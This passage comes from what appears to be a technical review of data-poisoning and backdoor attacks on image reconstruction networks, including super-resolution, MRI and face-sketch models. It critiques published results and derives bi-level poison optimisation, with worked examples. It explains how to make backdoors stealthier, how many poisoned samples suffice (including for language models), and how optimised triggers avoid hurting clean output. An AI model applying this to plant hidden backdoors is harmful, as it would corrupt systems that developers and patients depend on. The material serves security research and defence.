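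On TTSR, the same poison leaves a typical error of 15 to 22% of the range. SSIM is about 0.1 for four of the triggers, 0.172 for the warp and 0.400 for the reflection. Yang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "most backdoor triggers successfully compromised the model" at this poisoning rate, adding only that the attack generally works better on MASA-SR. They do not define what score counts as success. A uniform grey image would score about 13 dB against any target whose brightness typically differs from its average by 22% of the range, which is ordinary contrast for a photograph. A score of 13 dB is therefore not much evidence of a backdoor.

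The study also lacks a control, because it does not report how close an unpoisoned network's output comes to the false target. The failed colour attack on MASA-SR can serve as a rough substitute. If 9.35 dB is the score of an output unaffected by the trigger, and the output is a weighted mix of the true and false images, then the filter moves MASA-SR's output about 91% of the way to the target and TTSR's about 35%. A 35% mix would be a visible ghost image and could not pass off one picture as another.

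Averages can also hide what happens to individual photographs. The average of 16.30 dB for the reflection on TTSR could mean that every output moved a little over halfway to the target, or that about a third of the photographs switched completely and the rest stayed normal. In medical imaging, these would be very different failures for a patient. Small differences between TTSR's scores mean little, since the paper gives the same two figures (13.35 dB and 0.104) for the patch on CUFED5, the blend on CUFED5 and the blend on another test set, which looks like a copying error.

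### Why the networks might differ

Poor training does not seem to explain the TTSR result. Dai and Jiang (2026) independently ran both networks for an evasion attack in *RefSR-Adv* and measured 25.40 dB for a clean TTSR on CUFED5, close to the 25.65 dB above. They also observe that both networks shrink the reference image, which blurs out fine patterns. That may weaken some triggers, and TTSR could also leave a corner square unused because it copies texture only from the best-matching patch of the reference. But both properties apply to MASA-SR as well.

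Augmentation is a more promising explanation. Yang, Yang and colleagues trained TTSR on randomly flipped and rotated images. If the program turns the false target along with the rest of the pair, the network is trained on that target in eight orientations. A filter or colour shift looks the same in all of them, so it does not indicate which one to output. The network would therefore tend towards a blurred mixture, which would score about as badly as a grey picture. A training run without flips and rotations could test this conjecture. The explanation also depends on whether the MASA-SR training used the same augmentation, which Lu and colleagues do not mention.

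Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a different kind of augmentation explains the colour shift's result on MASA-SR. The network trains on random changes of brightness, colour and contrast, so it may learn to ignore a colour change. MASA-SR's design may also explain the result. One of its modules subtracts the average from each channel of the reference features, divides by the standard deviation, and then adjusts the result to match the small photograph. Lu and colleagues built this module to handle references of a different colour or brightness, and it would remove much of a uniform colour shift. A filter whose effect varies across the picture would survive better, which fits the scores. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

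The colour trigger also reduced MASA-SR's clean performance the most, by 2.57 dB. This would be expected if the network cannot detect the trigger, because training on the false target then also shifts its outputs for clean inputs.

### The cost to clean images

On CUFED5, MASA-SR lost between 0.83 and 1.31 dB with the other five triggers, and TTSR lost between 1.69 and 2.56 dB with each of the six. A 1 dB loss means the squared error is about a quarter higher, and a 2.56 dB loss means it is 80% higher. A developer with an unpoisoned network for comparison would notice the larger losses, but one who has only the poisoned dataset might attribute them to difficult data.

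The damage was much heavier on other test images. The warp trigger lowered MASA-SR's score on clean images from 29.10 to 15.38 dB on the comic drawings of Manga109, and from 25.43 to 18.57 dB on the city photographs of Urban100. The paper doesn't explain this, but the network may be mistaking clean drawings and façades for warped ones, since a slight bend leaves no distinctive mark. TTSR lost between 3.8 and 9.6 dB on Manga109, depending on the trigger. Both test sets use each image as its own reference, which probably makes the scores of unpoisoned networks unusually high and the drops larger. Lu and colleagues, who used the low-resolution image as the reference, measured at most 25.87 dB for TTSR on Urban100, against 31.64 dB in *BadRefSR*. Even so, the attack needs outputs for clean images to look normal, and it failed to achieve this on a routine test set where the score fell by more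 than 13 dB.

Yang, Chen and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 10 to 40%, on MASA-SR only. Even the lowest rate meant poisoning 1,187 pairs. Higher rates strengthened the backdoor but worsened the output for clean images. They consider 10% sufficient, but at the lower rates some photographs with the reflection trigger came out without the false target.

### A backdoor in face sketches

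In a smaller study, *Backdoor Attack against Face Sketch Synthesis*, Zhang and Ye (2023) replaced the target with something less conspicuous. They attacked MDAL, a network that turns a photograph of a face into a pencil-style sketch. The task is image translation, with no measurements or forward operator, but the network still trains on pairs and outputs an image, and the attacker again changes only data.

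The trigger is a 16 × 16 white square in the centre of a 250 × 200 photograph. The target is the correct sketch with its dark strokes deleted, which removes the hair, beard and most of the texture and leaves a faint outline. Each poisoned pair therefore has its own target, whereas a search for duplicates in the *BadRefSR* data would find one photograph more than two thousand times.

Zhang and Ye score sketches with the feature similarity index (FSIM), which compares low-level features of two images and reaches 100% when they are identical. On CUFSF, a collection of 1,194 people, they report these results against the artist's original sketch:

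| Poisoning rate | FSIM, clean photographs | FSIM, triggered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.89% | 58.41% |
| 10% | 70.89% | 58.24% |
| 15% | 70.99% | 59.35% |
| 20% | 71.01% | 58.73% |

An unpoisoned MDAL scores 70.76%, so the poisoning did not reduce clean performance. The artist's sketches with their dark strokes removed score 60.52%, close to the triggered outputs. This is consistent with the intended result but does not prove it, because a different kind of bad sketch could score the same. Individual results were judged by eye, and the study gives no attack success rate.

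In one failure the paper shows, strong light on a face made the white square hard to distinguish, and the backdoor did not fire at three of the four poisoning rates. On another photograph it fired at 5, 15 and 20% but not at 10%, which Zhang and Ye attribute to unstable training. A trigger that is obvious on most inputs can be hard to see on others, and an attack on a scanner would face the same problem with unusual anatomy.

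Zhang and Ye also hoped that the damage would not show in FSIM scores. The gap was small on their other dataset, CUFS, where the faint sketches scored 68.21% and normal MDAL output scored 72.75%. On CUFSF the gap is ten points, so anyone who scored triggered images would see it.

### Does the share or the number of poisoned pairs matter?

For an attacker who can only contribute data, the attack's practicality depends on whether it requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the training set or a fixed number of slices. Poisoning 20% of the fastMRI knee training set means altering about 195 of its 973 scans. If 250 slices were enough regardless of the total, the attacker would need to alter only seven scans.

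In the sketch study, the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter. Zhang and Ye say that a 5% poisoning rate does not work, despite good scores at that rate on CUFSF. They attribute this to two small collections of 188 and 123 people, where 5% is fewer than ten poisoned pairs. On CUFSF, it would be up to 60. However, the collections also differ in their artists and lighting, which may explain some of the difference in results.

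Abtahi and colleagues estimate that an attack needs 100 to 500 poisoned samples for a dataset of any size, and they attribute this to repetition. If training passes over the data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples expose the network to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times, regardless of how much clean data the dataset contains.

The most thorough evidence concerns text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.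 Fine-tuning experiments, which continue the training of a finished model, showed the same pattern. For images, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that success stayed almost constant as the training set shrank from three million examples, except with only 75 poisoned samples among more than a million, where dataset size did matter. Those models learn to match related examples, not to output pictures.

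The bound from Wang and colleagues suggests when such a rule should hold. For a long trigger, the bound is about E/p, where E is the model's ordinary error and p is the poisoning rate. If E falls in proportion to 1/N as the dataset size N grows, then E/p is proportional to 1/(N·p), and N·p is the number of poisoned samples. If E falls more slowly, say as 1/√N, that number must grow as √N to keep the same guarantee. A constant number is therefore plausible when the network learns the task quickly and nothing else resembles the trigger. An odd phrase in a document comes close to meeting the second condition, unlike a pattern in noisy measurements. When the trigger is hard to distinguish, the poisoning rate matters again, because the network's best output for an ambiguous input depends on how likely that input is to be clean.

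*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to get a particular case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of size N. The tolerable number would therefore grow with the dataset. This does not conflict with the language-model results, because the conjecture describes the limit for the best possible defence, which ordinary training is not designed to reach.

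A small number of poisoned samples has also worked against a network that outputs images, though the attacker had much more access. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a vision transformer that performs tasks such as denoising and removing rain, using 121 of 191,000 training samples (0.06%). Their attacker starts with a trained model, knows its weights, retrains it and publishes the result. This attacker can decide how often the network trains on the poisoned samples, which a data supplier cannot do. Abad, Picek and colleagues report the loss of quality instead of an attack success rate.

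TTSR gives the clearest reason not to apply a poison count from classifiers to reconstruction networks. It received about 2,374 poisoned pairs, nearly five times the upper end of Abtahi and colleagues' range, and still did not reproduce the target. Even for classifiers, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that results depend heavily on the test setup and may not generalise to realistic settings. Separating the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from that of their share in reconstruction would require an experiment that fixes the number and varies the amount of clean data. *BadRefSR* kept the dataset the same size throughout, so the number and the share always rose together.

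## Poisoning by bi-level optimisation, and how it compares with heuristics

A heuristic attacker finds out only after training whether the network learned to connect the trigger with the false target. For each candidate poison, a bi-level attacker estimates what network the victim would end up with after training on it, measures how well the backdoor works in that network, and adjusts the poison to make the backdoor work better.

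In principle, bi-level optimisation suits reconstruction because a backdoor there depends heavily on how training settles the conflict between clean and false targets. It also takes far more computation than heuristics, since every adjustment requires estimating the outcome of a whole training run. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the appeal of heuristic attacks to this computational difficulty, and *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) questions whether poisoning a linear classifier needs bi-level optimisation at all.

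### The two levels

Let u stand for everything the attacker may choose, such as the brightness of every pixel in the trigger. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on the poisoned data, which produces the weights

θ*(u) = the θ that minimises L(θ; clean pairs and poisoned pairs made with u)

The outer problem is the attacker's. For a reconstruction backdoor with trigger t and target b, it is to choose the u that minimises

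F = average of ‖R(y + t; θ*(u)) − b‖² + λ · average of ‖R(y; θ*(u)) − x‖²

The first average measures how far triggered outputs are from the backdoor target. The second measures the error on clean inputs, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. The problem usually also limits the size of the trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) sets up classifier backdoors in the same way, with attack success and clean accuracy in the outer problem and retraining an existing model in the inner one. To attack without a trigger, the attacker drops the first average and maximises the second.

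Which problem is outer and which is inner reflects the attacker's access. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, puts the model's weights in the outer problem and the trigger in the inner one. This fits an attacker who controls training and can choose the weights and trigger together. An attacker who only supplies data cannot choose the weights and can only predict how the data will affect the victim's training.

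Setting a trigger by hand is also an attempt to solve the outer problem, by guesswork. Goldblum and colleagues describe other poisoning methods as heuristic approaches to the bi-level problem. If F is the measure and the victim trains exactly as the attacker assumed, an exact bi-level solution therefore cannot do worse than a heuristic one under the same limits. Real attackers have only approximate solutions and imperfect knowledge of the victim, so the advantage has to be shown by experiment.

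### The outer gradient

To improve the poison in small steps, the attacker needs the gradient of F with respect to u. The poison affects F directly, because the trigger is in the input at the time of use, and indirectly, because it changes the weights. The indirect effect is the hard part. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, derive it from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero when training has finished. If u changes slightly, the weights must move just enough to make that gradient zero again. This gives

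dF/du = ∂F/∂u − (∂²L/∂u∂θ) · (∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

The first term is the poison's direct effect on the attacker's error. In the second term, ∂F/∂θ measures how that error changes with the weights. The Hessian, ∂²L/∂θ², is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It measures the loss's curvature, and the higher the curvature, the less the weights move when the poison changes. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂u∂θ measures how much a change in the poison changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. The formula assumes that training reaches a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Mehra and Hamm note that the second assumption generally fails for neural networks.

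### An example with one weight

Suppose a finished reconstruction network has one remaining adjustable weight θ, which brightens a pixel by θ·s, where s is the strength of the trigger pattern in the input. Clean inputs contain the pattern by chance, with an average squared strength of 1. The attacker poisons 10% of the pairs, gives their inputs the pattern at strength u, and makes their targets one unit too bright. The training loss is

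L = 0.9·θ² + 0.1·(uθ − 1)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives θ* = u/(9 + u²).

At inference, the trigger has strength 1, whatever its strength in the training files, and the output moves a fraction θ* of the way to the target. If we leave out the clean term for now, F = (θ* − 1)².

The obvious heuristic is to train with the trigger at the strength it will have at test time, u = 1. This gives θ* = 0.10, so the output moves 10% of the way to the attacker's target. At this point the mixed derivative is 0.4uθ − 0.2 = −0.16 and the second derivative is 1.8 + 0.2u² = 2, so θ* rises by 0.08 per unit of u. Since ∂F/∂θ = 2(0.1 − 1) = −1.8, the outer gradient is −1.8 × 0.08 = −0.144. The negative sign means that a stronger training trigger would reduce the attacker's loss F. The gradient reaches zero at u = 3, where the output moves 17% of the way. The effect weakens at higher u and is back to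 10% at u = 9.

In the earlier one-scene example, the best trigger strength for training equalled the strength at deployment. That network could learn any response to the trigger, while this one can only respond in proportion to it, like the linear classifiers that Flynn and colleagues studied.

Optimisation increases the effect by two thirds, but a 17% change is still too small for a working backdoor. If the attacker may also exaggerate the false target, a target of six units of brightness at u = 3 gives θ* = 1, and triggered outputs match the intended value exactly. Clean outputs are then typically wrong by one unit too, because clean inputs contain the pattern at about the same strength. With λ = 1, the best compromise moves triggered outputs halfway to the intended value and changes clean ones by just as much. No choice of training data can help the attacker, because this network cannot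 separate the trigger from ordinary variation.

### Three ways to approximate the gradient

A real network has far too many weights to use the exact formula. E2E-VarNet has about 30 million, so its Hessian would have 900 trillion entries and take up 3.6 petabytes at four bytes each. Retraining the network for every adjustment is also impractical, since 200 adjustments would take more than six months if one training run took a day.

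**Implicit differentiation** uses the same formula without building or inverting the Hessian. An iterative solver finds the vector it needs, (∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ, from products of the Hessian with trial vectors, which take little computation. The method is unreliable when some combinations of weights barely affect the training loss, because the solver then has little information to determine the vector along those combinations. On small synthetic problems with a singular Hessian, Mehra and Hamm found that it failed to reach the solution even after they added a stabilising term.

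**Differentiating through training steps** means running a short training run of T gradient descent steps and applying the chain rule backwards through all of them. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) brought this approach to neural network poisoning, optimising one poisoned example at a time and keeping its label fixed. The standard backward method stores the weights at every step. For E2E-VarNet, that takes 120 megabytes per step, or 120 gigabytes for 1,000 steps, not counting the network's intermediate results. A forward version doesn't need to store these weights, but its running time is multiplied by the number of values the attacker optimises, which is 102,400 for a trigger covering a 320 × 320 image.

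Attackers therefore simulate only a few steps, and a short simulation can suggest changing the trigger in the wrong direction. In the one-weight example, a single step from θ = 0 produces a weight proportional to u, so a stronger training trigger always looks better. The decline beyond u = 3 appears only after more steps.

**Penalty methods** let the attacker vary the poison and the weights together, but penalise weights at which training would not have stopped. The attacker minimises

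F(u, θ) + (γ/2) · ‖∂L/∂θ‖²

and gradually raises γ. Mehra and Hamm prove that, under certain conditions, the result approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions of the original problem. While γ is small, the poison relies on weights that the victim's training would never produce. The penalty is also zero at maxima and saddle points of the training loss, so they add a term that steers the weights towards low loss.

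The table compares the methods' computational requirements, where T is the number of simulated training steps. The last column gives the best training strength each method finds in the one-weight example, where the correct answer is 3. The runs that simulate training steps start at θ = 0 and use a step size of 0.1.

| Method | Memory grows with | Time grows with | Answer in the one-weight example |
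|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | poison + weights | T | 3.0 |
| Through training steps, backwards | poison + T × weights | T | no limit after 1 step; 5.5 after 2; 3.2 after 10 |
| Through training steps, forwards | poison × weights | T × poison | the same |
| Penalty | poison + weights | T | 1.3 at γ = 1; 3.0 at γ = 100 |

Mehra and Hamm timed 10,000 outer updates on a synthetic problem, with ten inner steps each. The backward method took 115 seconds, implicit differentiation 64 and the penalty method 53. The differences in accuracy were larger on a real network. One test used bi-level optimisation to reduce the influence of wrong labels in a set of CIFAR-10 photographs, half of which were mislabelled. The penalty method reached 79.0% accuracy and implicit differentiation 68.1%. But they could run only one inner step per update with a Wide ResNet classifier, which has about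 36 million weights, slightly more than E2E-VarNet.

Dropping the indirect term reduces computation. The attacker trains a surrogate model for a while, improves the trigger with the surrogate's weights held fixed, and repeats. This can work for optimising a trigger, because the trigger also appears at the time of use and so affects F directly. But it gives no direction for choosing something that exists only in the training files, such as u in the one-weight example or a false target.

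False targets are also difficult to optimise against the fastMRI baseline, which minimises absolute error. The gradient of this loss depends on whether an output is above or below its target, but not on how far. A small change to a false target almost never changes that gradient, so the mixed derivative is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the target. To optimise it, the attacker would have to compute the attack as if the victim used a smoother loss.

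### The comparison on reconstruction networks

Vardaan Taneja, Pin-Yu Chen, Yuguang Yao and Sijia Liu compared heuristic and bi-level backdoors in *When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?*, a paper for the 2022 ICASSP conference on signal processing. Trained reconstruction networks had already been shown to be vulnerable to evasion attacks, and the team described their study as the first to evaluate poisoning during training. Basic backdoor attacks, which embed a trigger using heuristic rules, performed poorly, although they had worked well on classifiers. The team then proposed a bi-level method for generating the poison and found that it performed significantly better.

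The abstract describes both findings without naming a network or dataset, or giving a poisoning rate, trigger size or score. It therefore shows that bi-level optimisation helped, but not by how much. A significant improvement on a poor result may still be poor, as in the one-weight example, where optimisation added two thirds to an effect too small to matter. The abstract also doesn't say whether the team optimised the poison against the victim's own network or a surrogate, which would make a large difference to a real attacker.

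The first finding is plausible because squared-error training blends conflicting targets, but it is not a general rule. Yang and colleagues later got fixed triggers to work on one of their two super-resolution networks, although those triggers never passed through a forward operator. The failures that Taneja and colleagues report could come from their choice of networks, triggers or poisoning rate.

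A fair comparison would also give the heuristic attacker time to experiment. In the one-weight example, an attacker who trains at strengths 1, 3 and 9 and keeps the best finds the optimum without calculating a gradient. Trial and error is impractical for a pattern of 102,400 pixels. A gradient should help most there, because one calculation shows how to change every pixel. It is unknown how much of the reported improvement would remain against a well-tuned heuristic.

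### Optimised and fixed poison in other tasks

The clearest numerical comparison comes from Mehra and Hamm, who poisoned a logistic regression classifier trained on the MNIST handwritten digits to cause particular misclassifications. The heuristic was label flipping, which gives unchanged images wrong labels. The table shows success rates in per cent. The figures for the method that differentiates through the training steps are copied from an earlier paper.

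| Poisoning rate | Label flipping | Through training steps | Implicit differentiation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| 2% | 12.1 | 15 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| 4% | 24.4 | 35 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| 6% | 32.9 | – | 71.5 | 70.0 |

With the two better solvers, 2% of optimised poison had a larger effect than 6% of flipped labels. At a 4% poisoning rate, the weakest bi-level method gained about 11 points over label flipping and the better ones gained another 25, so the choice of solver mattered even more than the decision to optimise. The optimised attacks could change the images without limit, while label flipping could not change them at all, so part of the gain may come from that freedom rather than from the optimisation itself.

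They also tested the attack with a limit on visible changes, adding a single poisoned picture to make a dog-versus-fish classifier mislabel one chosen photograph. At the same distortion, the bi-level attack succeeded more often than an earlier method that only made the poison resemble the chosen photograph in the network's internal features. The bi-level attack kept that resemblance as an extra term, so it improved on the heuristic rather than replacing it. The victim retrained only the last layer, which makes the inner problem much easier than training a reconstruction network from scratch.

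Regression is closer to reconstruction in that the model outputs a number and an attack can succeed to varying degrees. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) reports results, averaged over five cases, for an attack on regression models with 100 training points each. The attacker shifts the training data, within a limit on the total change, to maximise error on a validation set known in advance. The attack also raised error on a separate test set that the attacker had not used. This is evidence that such poisoning affects more than the examples it was optimised against, but the problem is tiny compared with the 34,742 slices of fastMRI, and the attack has no trigger.

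Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by making its outputs similar for two randomly altered copies of the same picture. A separate classifier then works from those outputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, argue that fixed triggers do badly here because the random alterations damage the trigger and the loss pushes the outputs for different pictures apart even when the pictures share it. In reconstruction, too, a heuristic that works on ordinary classifiers is applied to a training objective it was not designed for.

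Their attacker contributes 1% of the training images, all from the target class, which is the class the attacker wants triggered images to be mistaken for. A small network generates a faint trigger for each image, changing no pixel by more than 8 out of 255. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 object classes, the final classifier assigned the following percentages of triggered images to the target class.

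| Victim's training method | Fixed patch | Fixed frequency pattern (CTRL) | Bi-level trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 6.2 | 46.6 | 96.5 |
| BYOL | 13.9 | 43.2 | 99.8 |
| SimSiam | 13.1 | 35.6 | 98.6 |

Accuracy on clean pictures stayed within a quarter of a point of an unpoisoned network's.

The attack is harder than the 1% poisoning rate suggests, because it means poisoning 1,300 pictures of one class, the average size of a whole class in this dataset. On CIFAR-100, a smaller set, the attacker poisoned all 500 apple images. The bi-level trigger's advantage over fixed triggers varies. With BYOL on CIFAR-100, it reached 92.1%, compared with 85.7% for CTRL.

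Unlike the fixed triggers, the bi-level trigger adapts to each picture and was optimised against simulated training. To separate these effects, Sun and colleagues optimised the same generator on CIFAR-10 without the inner level, which simulates training. Removing it cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 72% with SimCLR, from 97% to 60% with BYOL and from 85% to 17% with SimSiam. An unoptimised generator scored 12 to 13%, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

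They achieved this without the full outer gradient. Their algorithm alternates between training a surrogate and improving the trigger with the surrogate's weights fixed, which is the shortcut that drops the indirect term. *Graph Backdoor* (2020), which attacks networks that classify graphs, also alternates between model and trigger, using a fixed ratio of inner to outer steps. The benefit may come mainly from testing the trigger on a network that keeps changing as it trains on the poison. Attacks that optimise a trigger by gradient descent on a single fixed network, such as *I2I Backdoor*, do not test it this way.

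These success rates do not carry over to reconstruction as numbers, because the final classifier only has to prefer one class.

### What the attacker must know

To solve the inner problem exactly, an attacker would need the victim's training data, network, loss, augmentation, training length and random starting weights. Some studies assume the attacker has nearly all of this. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025), on transport systems, assumes full knowledge of the data and the model. That assumption is plausible when a developer downloads fastMRI and runs its published baseline code, since an attacker can download both too. An outsider could replicate much less of the training setup at a hospital that trains on its own scans.

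Sun and colleagues tested how well the attack works when the victim differs from the surrogate network used to optimise the trigger. They optimised the trigger with SimSiam training, using a ResNet-18 surrogate for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed between 87% and 93% across eight convolutional networks. Halving or doubling the victim's batch size or learning rate left it between 89% and 93%. When 99% of the victim's pictures came from a different dataset, success was 99%, with poisoned pictures still making up 1% of the total. On ImageNet-100, success fell from 96% to 83% when the victim was a vision transformer, which is built quite differently from the surrogate.

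A further test used MoCo, another contrastive method. The printed results give an unpoisoned network a 91% attack success rate, which cannot be right, and the table seems to have been swapped with the adjacent one. If so, the bi-level trigger succeeded 82% of the time on MoCo, compared with 27% for CTRL.

The surrogate's training method made a bigger difference than most changes to the victim. Against a BYOL victim, a trigger optimised with SimSiam succeeded 95% of the time, but one optimised with BYOL succeeded only 76% of the time, so the closest copy of the victim was not the best surrogate. Optimising a trigger for the wrong kind of training worked much less well. Narcissus, which was designed for labelled data, reached 73% on SimCLR but only 3% on SimSiam, even with four times the allowed pixel change.

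Simulating the victim's training can help a trigger survive data augmentation. Sun and colleagues included random blurring in the surrogate's training. When the victim also used blurring, their trigger kept a 99% success rate on ImageNet-100, while CTRL's fell from 36% to 1%. An attacker on MRI could similarly optimise the trigger over many random undersampling masks, so that it doesn't depend on k-space lines that later scans skip. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

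Fresh initialisation is a separate risk for the attacker, because a large network can fit the same data with many different sets of weights. Mehra and Hamm's penalty method naturally finds the "optimistic" solution, in which the attacker gets the most favourable set, but the victim's random starting weights may lead to a different one. Attackers usually guard against this by optimising against several starting points, and Sun and colleagues regularly restart their surrogate from new random weights. The backdoor still formed when their victims trained from scratch, for 800 epochs (passes over the data) in one comparison, so neither new starting weights nor long training was enough to remove the advantage.

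There is similar evidence for smaller models. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) tests its poisoned MNIST data on a linear model trained from scratch for 1,000 steps. A method with a fuller inner loop beat methods that update poison and model in a single loop, but the paper also reports that the solver's settings greatly affect the result. Because a regularised linear model has essentially one solution, these results provide little evidence about initialisation in a deep network.

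Choosing the wrong surrogate may weaken an attack on a reconstruction network more than an attack on a classifier. With the filter trigger from *BadRefSR*, an attacker using MASA-SR as the surrogate would have expected a nearly perfect substitution, but a TTSR victim would have produced only a ghost image.

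## Optimised triggers and disguised targets

A compromise between hand-made triggers and full bi-level optimisation is to take one trained network, keep its weights fixed and adjust the poison by gradient descent. This takes seconds or minutes because the attacker doesn't simulate the victim's training, but it doesn't account for how training on the poison changes the weights.

### An evasion attack as the trigger

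A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that pushes a trained network's output in a chosen direction when someone adds it to almost any input. It was invented for evasion attacks, and *I2I Backdoor* uses one as a trigger. The backdoor target b is a picture of a bug. With the weights fixed at θ₀, the attacker looks for the trigger t that minimises

‖R(y + t; θ₀) − b‖

The search uses 10 images, with about 20 gradient steps on each, and t can change each pixel by at most 15 out of 255. The search took 18 seconds for DPIR, a denoising network, and 128 seconds for the slowest of five networks.

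This is the first term of the bi-level objective with the weights frozen. The attacker then trains the network on the trigger to complete the backdoor. If the trigger already pushes the output towards the target, this training should need to change the weights less and so do less harm to ordinary images. The paper doesn't report how far the trigger moves the output before this training.

The attacker in this scenario publishes a trained network for others to download. They control the whole training process and optimise the trigger on the victim network, so the attack is not pure data poisoning.

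### Two losses with conflicting gradients

Backdoor training minimises two losses, one for clean inputs and one for triggered inputs:

L_clean = ‖R(y) − x‖

L_backdoor = ‖R(y + t) − b‖

If the attacker simply adds them, the larger loss can dominate training. The I2I team tried fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and three methods that adjust the balance during training. One of these is PCGrad, short for "project conflicting gradients". For each batch, it compares the gradient of the clean loss, g_c, with that of the backdoor loss, g_b. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps one task harms the other, and PCGrad removes the conflicting part of the backdoor gradient:

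g_b ← g_b − (g_b · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) · g_c

For example, suppose a network has two weights, with g_c = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product is −0.6, so PCGrad changes g_b to (0, 0.8). This changes the combined gradient from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.8). For a small step, the clean loss then falls 2.5 times as fast as before, and the backdoor loss a tenth as fast. This version of PCGrad therefore favours clean images when the tasks conflict.

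Someone who only supplies data cannot manipulate gradients in this way, but fixed weights give nearly the same result. On DPIR with the optimised trigger, they gave an SSIM of 0.896 on clean images and 0.994 between triggered outputs and the target, compared with 0.894 and 0.999 for PCGrad. The main benefit of the adaptive methods was faster convergence. If both losses are averages of squared errors, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 amount to ordinary training with a 10% poisoning rate. A data supplier with a good copy of the victim network might therefore do almost as well, though the I2I paper did not test this.

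Raising the backdoor's fixed weight from 0.1 to 0.9 on DPIR greatly reduced clean performance and hardly improved the backdoor. This fits the one-scene example, where a higher poisoning rate adds little once the network can easily recognise the trigger.

Yu and colleagues faced a similar conflict in their earlier attack on image compression. Their attacker updates the network and the trigger generator in turn, which is closer to bi-level optimisation because the trigger keeps adapting to the changing weights. To stop one objective from overwhelming another, they replaced some sums of two related losses with the larger loss. In the attack that inflates the compressed file, this change raised the size for triggered images from 8.5 to 9.5 bits per pixel.

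### What the optimised trigger improves

The table gives SSIM scores for PCGrad training in the denoising and super-resolution experiments from *I2I Backdoor*. The first number in each pair measures how closely clean outputs match the true image, and the second measures how closely triggered outputs match the bug picture. The blend and reflection triggers overlay the bug picture at 10% strength, so inputs with these triggers already contain a faint copy of the target.

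| Trigger | DPIR, denoising | MPRNet, super-resolution | MIRNet, super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.894 / – | 0.874 / – | 0.867 / – |
| Patch | 0.737 / 1.000 | 0.872 / 0.499 | 0.865 / 0.996 |
| Colour shift | 0.795 / 0.990 | 0.834 / 0.390 | 0.832 / 0.869 |
| Filter | 0.680 / 0.984 | 0.766 / 0.231 | 0.644 / 0.924 |
| Blend | 0.883 / 0.930 | 0.652 / 0.604 | 0.686 / 0.349 |
| Reflection | 0.886 / 0.985 | 0.842 / 0.746 | 0.675 / 0.878 |
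| Random noise | 0.865 / 0.997 | 0.809 / 0.978 | 0.805 / 0.971 |
| Optimised | 0.894 / 0.999 | 0.872 / 0.988 | 0.869 / 0.995 |

Both the patch and the optimised trigger make DPIR reproduce the target almost perfectly. Clean performance falls from 0.894 to 0.737 with the patch but stays at 0.894 with the optimised trigger. A developer who tested the network on ordinary photographs would probably notice the patch backdoor but miss the optimised one.

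A stronger signal doesn't explain this. The patch covers 1/64 of the picture. If it differs from the pixels underneath by half the brightness range, its root-mean-square size over the whole picture is 0.5/8, or about 16 out of 255. The optimised trigger is at most 15 out of 255, so the two have similar energy but spread it differently.

With the patch backdoor, ESRGAN, another of the five networks, performed well on either clean or triggered inputs, but not both. In denoising, it reproduced the target with an SSIM of 0.973, but clean performance fell from 0.911 to 0.499. In super-resolution, clean performance barely changed, at 0.855, but the triggered output scored only 0.269 against the target.

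The random-noise trigger is the most useful comparison because it covers every pixel, like the optimised trigger, but involves no optimisation. Optimisation made almost no difference in super-resolution on ESRGAN, where the random-noise trigger scored 0.875 on clean images and 0.991 on triggered ones, and the optimised trigger scored 0.873 and 0.997. In denoising on the same network, clean performance fell to 0.591 with random noise, compared with 0.909 with the optimised trigger. A likely reason is that clean inputs to a denoiser are also noisy, which makes a noise trigger hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. If so, optimisation would help most when a simple trigger resembles normal variation in the input, as is usually the case in low-dose CT.

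Small differences in these scores mean little. In denoising, MPRNet scored higher on clean images with the optimised backdoor (0.915) than without any backdoor (0.908). When DPIR was trained with fixed loss weights, the reflection trigger scored almost the same as the optimised one (0.895 and 0.994 against 0.896 and 0.994). With each trigger's best weighting method, the optimised trigger has the highest combined score on all five networks in both tasks, but sometimes by less than 0.005 out of a possible 2.

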